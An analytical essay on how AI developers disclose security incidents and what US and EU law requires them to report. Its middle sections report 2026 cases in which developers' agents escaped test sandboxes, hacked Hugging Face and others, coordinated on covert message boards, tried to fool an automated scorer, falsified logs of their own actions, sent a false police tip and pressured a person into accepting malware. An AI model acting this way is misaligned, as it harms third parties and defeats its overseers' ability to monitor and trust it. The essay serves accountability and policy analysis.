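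The incentives also differ, so executives are probably more eager to report misuse than theft. A developer that reports misuse gets credit for catching the culprit and gives other possible victims a useful warning, though it also shows customers and officials that its product can help hackers. A developer that reports a theft admits that it failed to prevent one, and it may face lawsuits and lose customers.

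Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that hostile states or its own employees could gain unauthorised access to its models and other intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company also disclosed that it had delayed training a new model to strengthen its protection against the theft of weights, NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports. The press accounts give a date and a number of targets for the misuse of Claude Code, but describe theft only as a possibility.

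Anthropic may have had no theft to report. Companies also normally describe risks as things that could happen, and this wording can cover events that have already occurred, so investors can't tell from it whether something has happened. For example, NDTV Profit's summary includes a warning that safeguards might be "inadvertently disabled", and Anthropic had reported in August that this had happened to its own filters.

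### Only public incidents can be counted

The table leaves out incidents that went unnoticed or undisclosed, so it can't show how often thefts happen or which kind of incident is most common. Exposures are easy to find because the material is on the open internet, and copying a model through millions of queries leaves a long trail in the developer's logs. But someone who uses a stolen password to take a few pages of research notes may leave almost no trace that anyone would think to check.

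The people who took things in these cases also behaved conspicuously. One posted LLaMA's weights for anyone to download. Ding presented his company at an investor conference in Beijing while still employed by Google, and the group with access to Mythos showed it to a news agency. An intelligence service that had copied a training method would have good reason to avoid such behaviour. RAND's experts said that state attacks rarely become public, so the table would probably not include such a theft even if they were fairly common.

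Comparisons between companies are just as unreliable. Anthropic accounts for five of the eight rows, and Google and Meta for one each. Anthropic may be more careless, but it also disclosed two of the five incidents itself, and the attention around Mythos gave reporters and hobbyists a strong reason to look for more.

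## The 2026 disclosures of break-ins by developers' own models

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves, using other programs) had broken into other organisations' systems during tests or training. In most cases the agents reached the internet because somebody had misconfigured an environment meant to be closed, or because they found flaws in the software that confined them. These disclosures test a developer's candour better than reports of misuse by hackers do, because the developer was at least partly at fault and the victim had often noticed nothing.

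### Ten days in July

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, according to a technical report OpenAI published that August. Hugging Face noticed first, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on 16 July, describes how an AI agent system carried out the entire intrusion, which the company had detected earlier that week. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but didn't know whose model was responsible.

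OpenAI did not yet know that it was behind the attack when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether its data had been affected. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its own research systems, which staff traced to a test of hacking skill. They found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had saved, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) says his favourite detail is that OpenAI discovered it was the attacker by asking the victim for help. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and made the news public on 21 July.

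OpenAI took eight days from the start of the break-in to notice anything wrong, and a ninth to connect the problem with Hugging Face. It told the public one day later, much faster than after its 2023 forum breach, which it did not publicly mention for over a year. But staying silent this time would have been risky, because Hugging Face had announced the attack, the police had a report of it, and Hugging Face's own records contained a clue that led to OpenAI.

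### Anthropic, Meta, Google and the Medicare portal

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The search began on 23 July, according to a letter to the company from Representative Greg Casar (2026), and by 30 July Anthropic had gone through 141,006 test runs. It found that Claude models had broken into three organisations, with the earliest break-in in April. *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, by O'Neill and Ghaffary, reports that neither Anthropic nor the victims had noticed. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, in records that its first search had missed.

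The other cases appear in the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). On 5 August Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company. On 18 September Google confirmed, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. On 24 September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that on 18 June an OpenAI agent had got into a public portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI had told his government about the incident on 10 September. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending, and the government said the agent had not accessed any personal information.

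| Case | Happened | Developer discovered | Affected party told | Public learned | Event to public | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July (first alert 19 July) | 20 July | 16 July (attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 10 days to OpenAI's role | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, three cases | April onwards | 23–30 July | By 30 July | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | Anthropic, in a review |
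| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August or September | By September | September | About 8 months | Anthropic, in a further search |
| Meta, one company | No date reported | No date reported | No date reported | 5 August | Unknown | Not reported |
| Google, three companies | May | No date reported | No date reported | 18 September | About 4 months | Not reported |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | No date reported | 10 September | 24 September | 98 days | Not reported |

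Nearly all of Anthropic's delay in disclosing the break-ins came before it discovered them. It had records of them for months but hadn't read the relevant ones. It published within about a week of starting to look. Casar wrote that nothing in Anthropic's reply to him suggested that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the three cases. That seems right, since a rival's embarrassment prompted the search.

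The Medicare delay is harder to judge because it is unclear when OpenAI discovered the access. OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government, which Albanese complained was too long. If OpenAI discovered the access in early September, it was slow to detect it but reported it promptly. If it knew in June, it withheld the information from a foreign government for most of the summer. OpenAI's quoted reply, that its models "took actions we did not intend", doesn't resolve this. The final fortnight, between telling the government and telling the public, was partly Australia's choice.

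Google also had an early reason to check its own tests. Irregular, a security startup, had run the tests in which Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models escaped. Anthropic described a fault in Irregular's test environment on 30 July, and an Irregular spokesperson later said that Meta's case involved the same issue. Meta disclosed its case six days after Anthropic's announcement. Google took 50 days, and did so only after a newspaper asked. Google may have spent part of that time investigating or talking to the victims, but the Associated Press does not say when Google informed them.

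### What OpenAI added to its first account

In its first post, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) named one of the models involved, admitted that it had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and called the incident "unprecedented". It did not give the dates when the attack began or when it discovered the attack. By 25 July Reuters was reporting, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had not noticed the attack for a week.

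The post also contained a misleading sentence. Directly after describing how a model got into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". Most readers would conclude that OpenAI had caught its agents attacking Hugging Face. In August OpenAI gave a much less flattering explanation, that the alert of 19 July concerned different activity, inside OpenAI, which had played no part in that attack. The sentence is defensible if "this anomalous activity" covers everything the agents did, and in the next paragraph OpenAI credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the intrusion into its servers.

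OpenAI revised the post a week later to say that the second model, which it had called "pre-release", was a research prototype that it had never meant to release. It added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and "a few accounts" in other tests. On the same day Hugging Face published a detailed technical timeline, and Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had yet to explain how its agents got out.

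OpenAI's technical report followed on 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives its length as 37 pages. The most important additions were warnings from before the attack:

- **26 May:** Agents reached the internet from OpenAI's research systems and used exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. Around the same time, an internal team noticed agents with internet access they weren't supposed to have.
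- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- **5 July:** Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI took the system offline that day and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

OpenAI said that the leaders in charge of detecting and handling incidents had not understood what the agents were doing, and conceded that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. It found no evidence connecting the May activity to the July attack. However, someone in the company had seen agents escaping their limits nearly eight weeks before OpenAI first noticed the attack's consequences on 19 July.

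The report also described the damage in more detail. The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of its source code. On 19 July they read 956 passwords, keys and similar secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. In the introduction, OpenAI says the activity had no impact on customer data or on how its products worked. That assurance doesn't cover model weights or algorithmic secrets, which outsiders would most want it to cover after an intruder had accessed a frontier developer's research systems.

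### Six days at OpenAI

On the day OpenAI published its report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a 91-page study describing six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Two of them are members of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in their data. They took no payment, though OpenAI let them use its models for the analysis.

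They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had first revealed the message board on 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference.

In its first post, OpenAI said that the agents had gone to Hugging Face for the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks they could not complete in the intended way. Some had experimented with falsifying records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the records the investigators examined contained at least one faked entry. The investigators found only small and obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler fakes, and any later account of the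 incident, including OpenAI's, depends on those records.

The study answers seven questions about the models and their behaviour. OpenAI set the study period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July onwards. This period left out the May warnings and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage, and how well OpenAI had investigated. The investigators could publish the terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. They say that any removal important to their conclusions is marked with a note.

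The investigators could ask for data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse the records. They warn that the model made mistakes, tended to accept the agents' point of view, and might have deceived them.

*Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved over one week, but the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out or check its claims. Someone who heard only that outsiders had investigated the incident could easily think they had checked the report. The paper praises the arrangement as "an excellent precedent", while a reader commenting on LessWrong's copy accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking the credit for independence. Both reactions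 are reasonable. OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted records that it could have kept to itself, but it also decided which dates the investigation would cover.

### How Anthropic's account changed

On 30 July Anthropic described its three cases as closer to operational failures than to model failures. It said Claude had attacked real targets, apparently because the model believed they were part of a simulation. Claude had been told in the tests' instructions that it had no internet access.

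A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also faulted the models for interpreting evidence to suit themselves and for being willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic admitted that a company-wide effort to strengthen security, begun in April, had missed evaluations, especially third-party ones. It had mostly relied on checking a sample of the records afterwards. It had since paused its hacking tests and restarted them with software that can block an escape attempt as it happens.

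In September Anthropic largely withdrew the explanation it had given in July. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

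Each revision made Anthropic look worse, which is a good reason to believe them. The revisions also show how much its first disclosure overstated how complete its search was, since a reader would naturally take the three reported cases to be the total. The 141,006 runs Anthropic searched were only those in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and it had overlooked a set of runs that belonged in that group. It found the missing runs in August while collecting records for METR. It then searched about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and reported no further case as severe as the four.

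Anthropic found the overlooked runs in August, but on 31 August it was still writing about three cases from its July disclosure. Its September account doesn't include the date it recognised the fourth case, so outsiders can't tell whether it knew by then. If it did, waiting a few days to disclose the case so that it could warn the victim first would have been reasonable.

Anthropic made two more disclosures in October. On 9 October it reported that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website while practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The site marked the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police. On 23 October Anthropic published its review of a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 had invented identities to pressure a real person into accepting malware.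 This fuller account came 80 days after the institute reported the incident on 4 August. Anthropic also found that the model was hard to divert from the attack, even after Anthropic told the model that it was dealing with real people.

METR also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four cases, on broader terms than it had at OpenAI. Anthropic gave METR an initial eight weeks, access to records from outside the period of the break-ins, and permission to hear confidential information from employees.

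### Letters from Congress

The first congressional letter after OpenAI's announcement was bipartisan. Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, wrote to OpenAI on 31 July to ask for a briefing. They expressed concern that the company had apparently failed to detect the attack while it was happening (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

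In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) on 10 August, Casar and 28 colleagues asked OpenAI 23 questions and told it to release its logs. They wanted a full timeline, the number of times in the past year that an internally used model had exceeded its authorised limits, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to anyone. Anthropic received a similar letter.

Anthropic replied on 24 August and OpenAI on 31 August. OpenAI referred Casar to its conference presentation, its blog, the METR and Redwood study, and reports by Hugging Face and JFrog, the company whose software the agents had exploited. On 2 September Casar told both companies that their replies were insufficient. Casar (2026) wrote to OpenAI that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release," and objected that those investigators could not examine the events in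 May or those after 13 July.

Casar's most serious complaint concerned the number of incidents. OpenAI had acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote but declined to describe or count them. He also said that Anthropic had not confirmed that its three cases were the only ones. Anthropic then disclosed a fourth that month.

He also asked whether OpenAI had told law enforcement or any government agency about the attack, and said the company named none in its reply. OpenAI's executives had not told the FBI about the 2023 forum breach. The omission mattered less this time because Hugging Face had reported the attack and OpenAI had announced its own role. The FBI declined to comment when Combs (2026) covered the story on 23 July in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*.

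Other parts of Casar's case are weaker. He wrote that OpenAI had let its tests continue after both the June and July warnings, but after the warning on 5 July OpenAI took the compromised system offline and restarted the hacking tests two days later. Releasing the logs he demanded would also expose working methods of attack and other people's credentials, though a developer could still release some logs safely. Anthropic declined to release its logs in August but published the record of Mythos 5's attack in September.

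Anthropic had told Casar that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the three break-ins, and he answered that nobody outside the company could check this without the logs. Anthropic's September tests mostly supported the claim. The hacking filters on one of its public models would have blocked all three attacks, and a separate safeguard in Claude Code would have blocked two. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but the release at least let outsiders examine one of the attacks in full.

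In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, the Democratic senator Blumenthal (2026) alleged that researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used the site to communicate for weeks. According to Blumenthal, the researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about this by June and had cut off the agents' access. If so, OpenAI had dealt with an incident on someone else's website and told nobody for about three months. That would resemble the 2023 forum breach more than anything in OpenAI's July account does, but this conclusion depends on what the researchers could infer from outside the company.

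Blumenthal also quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. He gave OpenAI until 24 September to list every case in which its agents had escaped and done something unauthorised.

### Dozens or tens of thousands

On 25 September, the day after Blumenthal's deadline, OpenAI announced that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways. The agents had read public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and data from the Census Bureau, and OpenAI had found no sign that they had compromised anything. Altman described an "extensive and ongoing review" of the agents' internet use. The next day Axios reported that tens of thousands of incidents were under review.

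It would be easy to read this as tens of thousands of attacks like the one on Hugging Face. But "under review" means that the reviewers had yet to decide how serious each incident was, and the number depends heavily on what they treat as one incident. The July attack alone could yield very different totals:

| What one counts | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Attacks on Hugging Face | 1 |
| Accounts used on other services | 4 |
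| Agents that took part | 700 |
| Recorded actions in the campaign | 17,600 |
| Messages and files on the main board | More than 70,000 |

The figure for actions comes from Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* and is close to Hugging Face's count of more than 17,000 recorded events. Similarly, the agents' nearly 20,000 posts on the German website could count as one incident or nearly 20,000.

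Anthropic's search shows how much the total can shrink during a review. An automated first pass through the 481 million records flagged 9.2 million that might show internet access, so Anthropic could truthfully have said at that point that it had millions of records under review. Claude then read the flagged records, and the search ended with the same four cases Anthropic already knew about. Those cases involved seven test runs, because Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked the same target in four of the runs.

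So a company could have dozens of confirmed break-ins and tens of thousands of incidents under review, because the first number would count victims or campaigns that somebody had investigated and the second would count individual runs or requests that a filter had flagged. Axios's number does show that the incidents disclosed by then came from an unfinished search, but it doesn't show that any developer had tens of thousands of break-ins or that OpenAI had a worse record than Anthropic.

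What counts as a break-in also matters. Reading a public page on a government website isn't a break-in, even if a developer didn't expect its agents to do it. The false police tip used a form open to anyone, so it was harmful but not an intrusion. Failed attacks are harder to classify. Transluce, a research lab, reported rudimentary and apparently unsuccessful attacks on Canada's national archive on 28 May and 9 June, but could not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. It also found an unsuccessful attack on a US Education Department website by agents that seemed to be OpenAI's. Anthropic said it had found no other case of "similar or worse severity", which does not rule out less severe ones, such as the police tip it disclosed in October.

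### How much credit the companies deserve

Common Dreams reported that some observers praised OpenAI's frankness in July. David Krueger, who founded an advocacy group opposed to the AI race, replied, "Let's not celebrate them for telling us about it." Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute argued that governments can't rely on companies to volunteer safety information.

OpenAI had some reason to publicise the attack, which showed how capable its models were. In the same post, it encouraged defenders to apply for special access to them. But the August report is hard to see as just advertising, because it disclosed that staff on call had let the test continue on 27 June and that an internal team had noticed unauthorised internet access in May. Outsiders would probably never have learned either fact otherwise. These disclosures gave OpenAI's critics their strongest evidence, and Casar used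 it a week later.

OpenAI disclosed what its agents did in May only after the July attack on Hugging Face had brought in journalists, Congress and outside investigators. The public first heard about the May activity at the conference on 5 August, ten weeks after the team had noticed it. OpenAI says it did not understand the activity's importance at the time, which may be true. But there is little reason to think it would have published an account if the July attack had never happened.

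Anthropic has the stronger claim to credit. The three organisations hadn't noticed the break-ins, so Anthropic could have told them privately, or told nobody, with a fair chance of not being found out. Instead it looked for incidents, published what it found, and later issued corrections that made the incidents look worse. In August it also voluntarily disclosed unrelated failures, such as accidentally training some models on their private reasoning, which it tries to avoid because it might teach them to hide their reasoning. Secrecy might not have lasted, since Irregular knew about the faulty test environment and worked for several developers, but Anthropic disclosed the break-ins before anyone outside had linked it to them.

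Anthropic had publicly described four break-ins, an attack during a British government test and a false police tip by 30 November, when Amodei denied that an incident had caused the company's training delay. Google's statement gave much less information. It confirmed three break-ins about four months after they happened, and only after a newspaper asked about them.

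## What the law requires developers to report

The public learned of Google's three break-ins because a newspaper asked about them. The law requires developers to report some security failures, but legislators designed most of the rules around deaths, stolen personal data and losses to investors. A theft from a frontier developer can be serious without involving any of these, at least at first.

### Five sets of rules

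California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, apply specifically to frontier developers. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". The act gives little detail on how to report an incident, so a Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains how. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. Laws on personal-data breaches and Item 1.05 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Form 8-K apply to companies in any industry.

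| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline | Does the public see it? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", in most cases one that has already done harm | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | No, but an anonymised yearly summary starts in 2027 | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
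| RAISE Act | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Only through the office's yearly report | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act and its code | Act: a "serious incident", such as a death or serious damage to property. Code: also a serious cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a serious breach | No | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
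| EU data-protection law (GDPR) | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The data-protection authority; the people affected if the risk is high | 72 hours to the authority | Only if someone publishes it | Up to 2 per cent of worldwide turnover or €10 million, whichever is higher |
| California's data-breach law | Theft of unencrypted data of listed kinds, such as Social Security numbers or passwords | The Californians affected; the attorney general if there are more than 500 | 30 days to the people affected | Yes, for the larger breaches | Damages, if customers sue |
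| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | A cyber incident that a listed company judges to be material | The SEC and investors | Four business days after that judgement | Yes | No fixed sum; the SEC can sue |

Much depends on definitions. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a critical safety incident is any of four things:

1. Someone accesses, changes or copies out a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
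2. A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm. The threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage to property. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, evades human control, or commits a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
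4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth can occur without harm. The public wouldn't see a report of any of them, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. The yearly summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or a developer's cybersecurity. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so anonymising their incidents could remove most of what an outsider would want to know.

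SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report, but oddly, its fines apply only to those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The fines are small for companies of that size. Anthropic's revenue in the year to 30 September 2026 was $35 billion, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, so the maximum fine for one violation is about 15 minutes of its revenue. The EU's maximum fine, 3 per cent of revenue, would be more than $1 billion.

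### Would OpenAI have had to report the forum breach?

In April 2023 OpenAI's executives told staff that a hacker had been in the company's internal forum. Of the rules above, only the data-breach laws existed at the time. The table below shows what each rule would have required if all of them had applied then as they do now. The last column covers a different case, in which a thief copies a frontier model's weights and nobody has yet been harmed.

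| Rule | Forum breach | Weights stolen, nobody hurt |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | No |
| RAISE Act | No | Apparently not |
| EU AI Act alone | No | Probably not |
| EU Code of Practice | Doubtful | Yes, within five days |
| Data-breach laws | No, on the facts reported | Arguable in the EU, no in California |
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | No, because OpenAI was private | Only for a listed company, and only if material |

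OpenAI might not have counted as a frontier developer under SB 53 when it was hacked. The act covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold. Even if the act had covered OpenAI, the company would not have had to report the hack, because the hacker took details from forum posts, not model weights, and nobody was injured.

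The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, so GPT-4 would have qualified. But the serious incidents listed in the AI Act are deaths and serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Stolen research notes don't fit easily under any of these. The code's "serious cybersecurity breach" category is more likely to apply, since officials could argue that it includes a theft of design details from a leading developer. OpenAI could reply that the code covers breaches involving its models, and that the hacker never reached the systems where it kept them.

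The data-breach laws are clearer, and they probably did not require OpenAI to report the forum hack. Forum posts contain employees' names, which are personal data under the GDPR, but that law would hardly apply to an American company's records of its American staff. California's law covers only certain listed kinds of data, and no report says that the hacker took any. OpenAI did face a penalty over its other failure that spring, the ChatGPT bug of March 2023. In December 2024 Italy's data-protection authority fined the company €15 million, partly because it had not notified the authority of the bug. OpenAI contested the fine. It had told the public about the bug in detail, but in the regulator's view it still should have notified the authority.

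If OpenAI had been listed on a stock exchange, it would have had to decide whether the breach was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably think it important. It could have argued that a few forum discussions made no difference to a company with a popular product and a new multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft. An investor might have answered that the money had mostly bought OpenAI's technical lead. If OpenAI had decided on Monday 10 April 2023 that the breach was material, it would have had to disclose it publicly by Friday 14 April, almost fifteen months before the New York Times reported it.

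As a private company, OpenAI would not have been required by any of these rules to tell the public about the forum breach. At most, it might have had to report the breach confidentially to the EU.

### A theft of weights before anyone is hurt

Under California's SB 53, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A foreign intelligence service could copy a company's best model in full, and the developer would not have to report the theft to California until someone was hurt.

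The 24-hour deadline does not fix this. It applies if the developer learns that a critical safety incident "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", but a theft of weights becomes such an incident only after it has caused harm. Read literally, the deadline covers a theft only if the stolen model has already injured someone and is about to injure someone else, even though the wording suggests a warning before any harm. A sensible company would warn the police anyway, but SB 53 would not require it to.

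A developer would also find it hard to know when the condition was met, because it can't monitor a stolen copy. If someone used the copy to plan a poisoning, the developer would have to find out about the poisoning, learn that an AI model had been used and establish that the model was its own. The 15 days start only when the developer discovers the incident.

The California act's chapter on whistleblowers defines a critical safety incident more broadly, to include a theft of model weights that results in "damage to, or loss of, property". That definition helps determine which employees the act protects, but it creates no duty to report. The legislature may have wanted to spare companies from reporting purely commercial losses, or the difference may be accidental.

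The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to report theft of a model's weights, even if no one was injured, provided the theft gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law, including its narrower definition of the events developers must report. New York kept a shorter reporting deadline than California's.

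The EU's code gives the best coverage. Its signatories promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it, and the code's examples include a thief or the model itself copying the weights. But the code is voluntary. A company that hasn't signed it must show some other way of complying with the act, and the act's own definition of a serious incident does not mention theft.

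European data-protection law might also require developers to report stolen model weights. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because someone may be able to extract the data from it. If the data can be extracted, a thief who takes the weights also takes personal data, and the developer would have 72 hours to notify its data-protection authority. This legal argument is not an established rule, and it would have a privacy regulator assess a theft whose main dangers are unrelated to privacy.

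Under the SEC's rule, whether a theft is material depends as much on the size of the company as on what was stolen. Anthropic, whose shares began trading in November 2026, earns nearly all its money from a few models, so losing the weights of its best one would almost certainly be material. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has enormous advertising revenue and could more plausibly decide that the same theft was immaterial, even though the stolen model would be just as dangerous. The US attorney general can delay a filing if publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and a theft by a foreign state might well meet that test.

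### What the definitions leave out

None of the rules written for AI clearly covers algorithmic secrets. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, but has no comparable requirement for research. The SEC's rule covers any information on a public company's systems, but only if the loss matters to investors. A developer may suffer more lasting damage if a rival copies an unpublished training method than if it copies last year's weights, but a private developer does not have to report the loss of the method to anyone.

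Every deadline in the first table also depends on the company finding something out. A theft that nobody notices doesn't have to be reported, so a developer with poor monitoring has fewer incidents to report than one with good monitoring. SB 53 doesn't set a standard for how hard a company must look for incidents.

A third gap is that developers may not have to report break-ins by their own models, such as those in 2026. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents injured nobody, so it falls outside SB 53's first and third categories, and nothing suggests damage on the scale of the second. It arguably fits the fourth, because Wijk and colleagues found that some of the agents had falsified records of their own actions, which looks like deceiving the developer. But an official would also have to decide whether this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If OpenAI did file a report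 with California, the public would not know. The EU's code lists a cyberattack by a model among the breaches to report within five days, but it is unclear how far that covers a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

In September 2026 a group called the Nightingale Collective published its findings about the German website that AI agents had used as a message board, and OpenAI confirmed that its models were involved. OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting model misbehaviour that doesn't look like a traditional security incident, and promised a framework within weeks. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, also quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who thought a disclosure framework would not be enough because "you can't disclose what you can't see." About 18,000 messages had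 accumulated in public before independent researchers worked out what was happening.

OpenAI is right that no standard existed, but it was still free to notify the website's owner or anyone else.

### The duty not to mislead

A company that doesn't have to report an incident can still break the law by making false or misleading statements about its security. SB 53 bans frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bans large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. Neither ban applies to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Only the attorney general can sue, and the $1 million limit on penalties applies.

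These bans could cover many claims about the security of model weights, since keeping a dangerous model away from thieves is part of managing catastrophic risk. They would rarely cover a false claim about customer data or training methods. Literal truth is not a complete defence, because the bans cover misleading statements as well as false ones. In 2023, Sam Altman gave the Senate a written statement about the controls OpenAI had built against the copying of data, which left out the forum breach. A case against that statement under these bans would have been hard to win. An attorney general would have had to show that the omission made the statement misleading on a matter of catastrophic risk, and overcome the argument that Altman was honestly describing real controls.

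The good-faith exception matters for honest mistakes, such as Anthropic's February 2026 description of its classifiers, which were off for its contractors at the time. If nobody responsible for the statement knew this, it was made in good faith. Whether it was reasonable would depend on how carefully anyone had checked.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a broader power to act against almost any company that deceives its customers, including business customers, about something likely to affect their choices. It does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. The FTC has often used this power against misleading security claims. In 2020, for example, it accused the video-calling company Zoom of promising stronger encryption than it provided. A first case usually ends in an order rather than a fine, but the order can last 20 years and require regular outside assessments,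 and the fines for violating it are large.

The law treats withholding a breach from the public differently from withholding it from an investigator. In 2016 hackers took data on 57 million Uber users and drivers while the FTC was already investigating an earlier breach at the company. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and did not disclose the breach for a year. A jury later convicted its security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. Nobody has reported anything similar at OpenAI, but the FTC opened an investigation of its data-security practices, among other things, in July 2023. If the FTC's questions covered the forum breach, OpenAI had to answer them truthfully, and the public would not have seen the answers.

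On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, so that disclosure can't have prompted it. The inquiry isn't an accusation, but the FTC can demand internal documents and could compare a company's statements with its records, which customers can't do.

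### SolarWinds and its website

The best-known lawsuit over the claims on a company's security page was against SolarWinds, a Texas company that makes network management software. Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates to one of its products, and up to 18,000 customers had installed the updates by the time the attack became public in December 2020.

In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for fraud. Much of the case concerned a "Security Statement" on the company's website, written for customers but also available to investors. In it, SolarWinds claimed to use strong passwords, limit what staff could access, and follow recognised standards. The SEC quoted internal messages and presentations in which employees described serious failures in the same areas.

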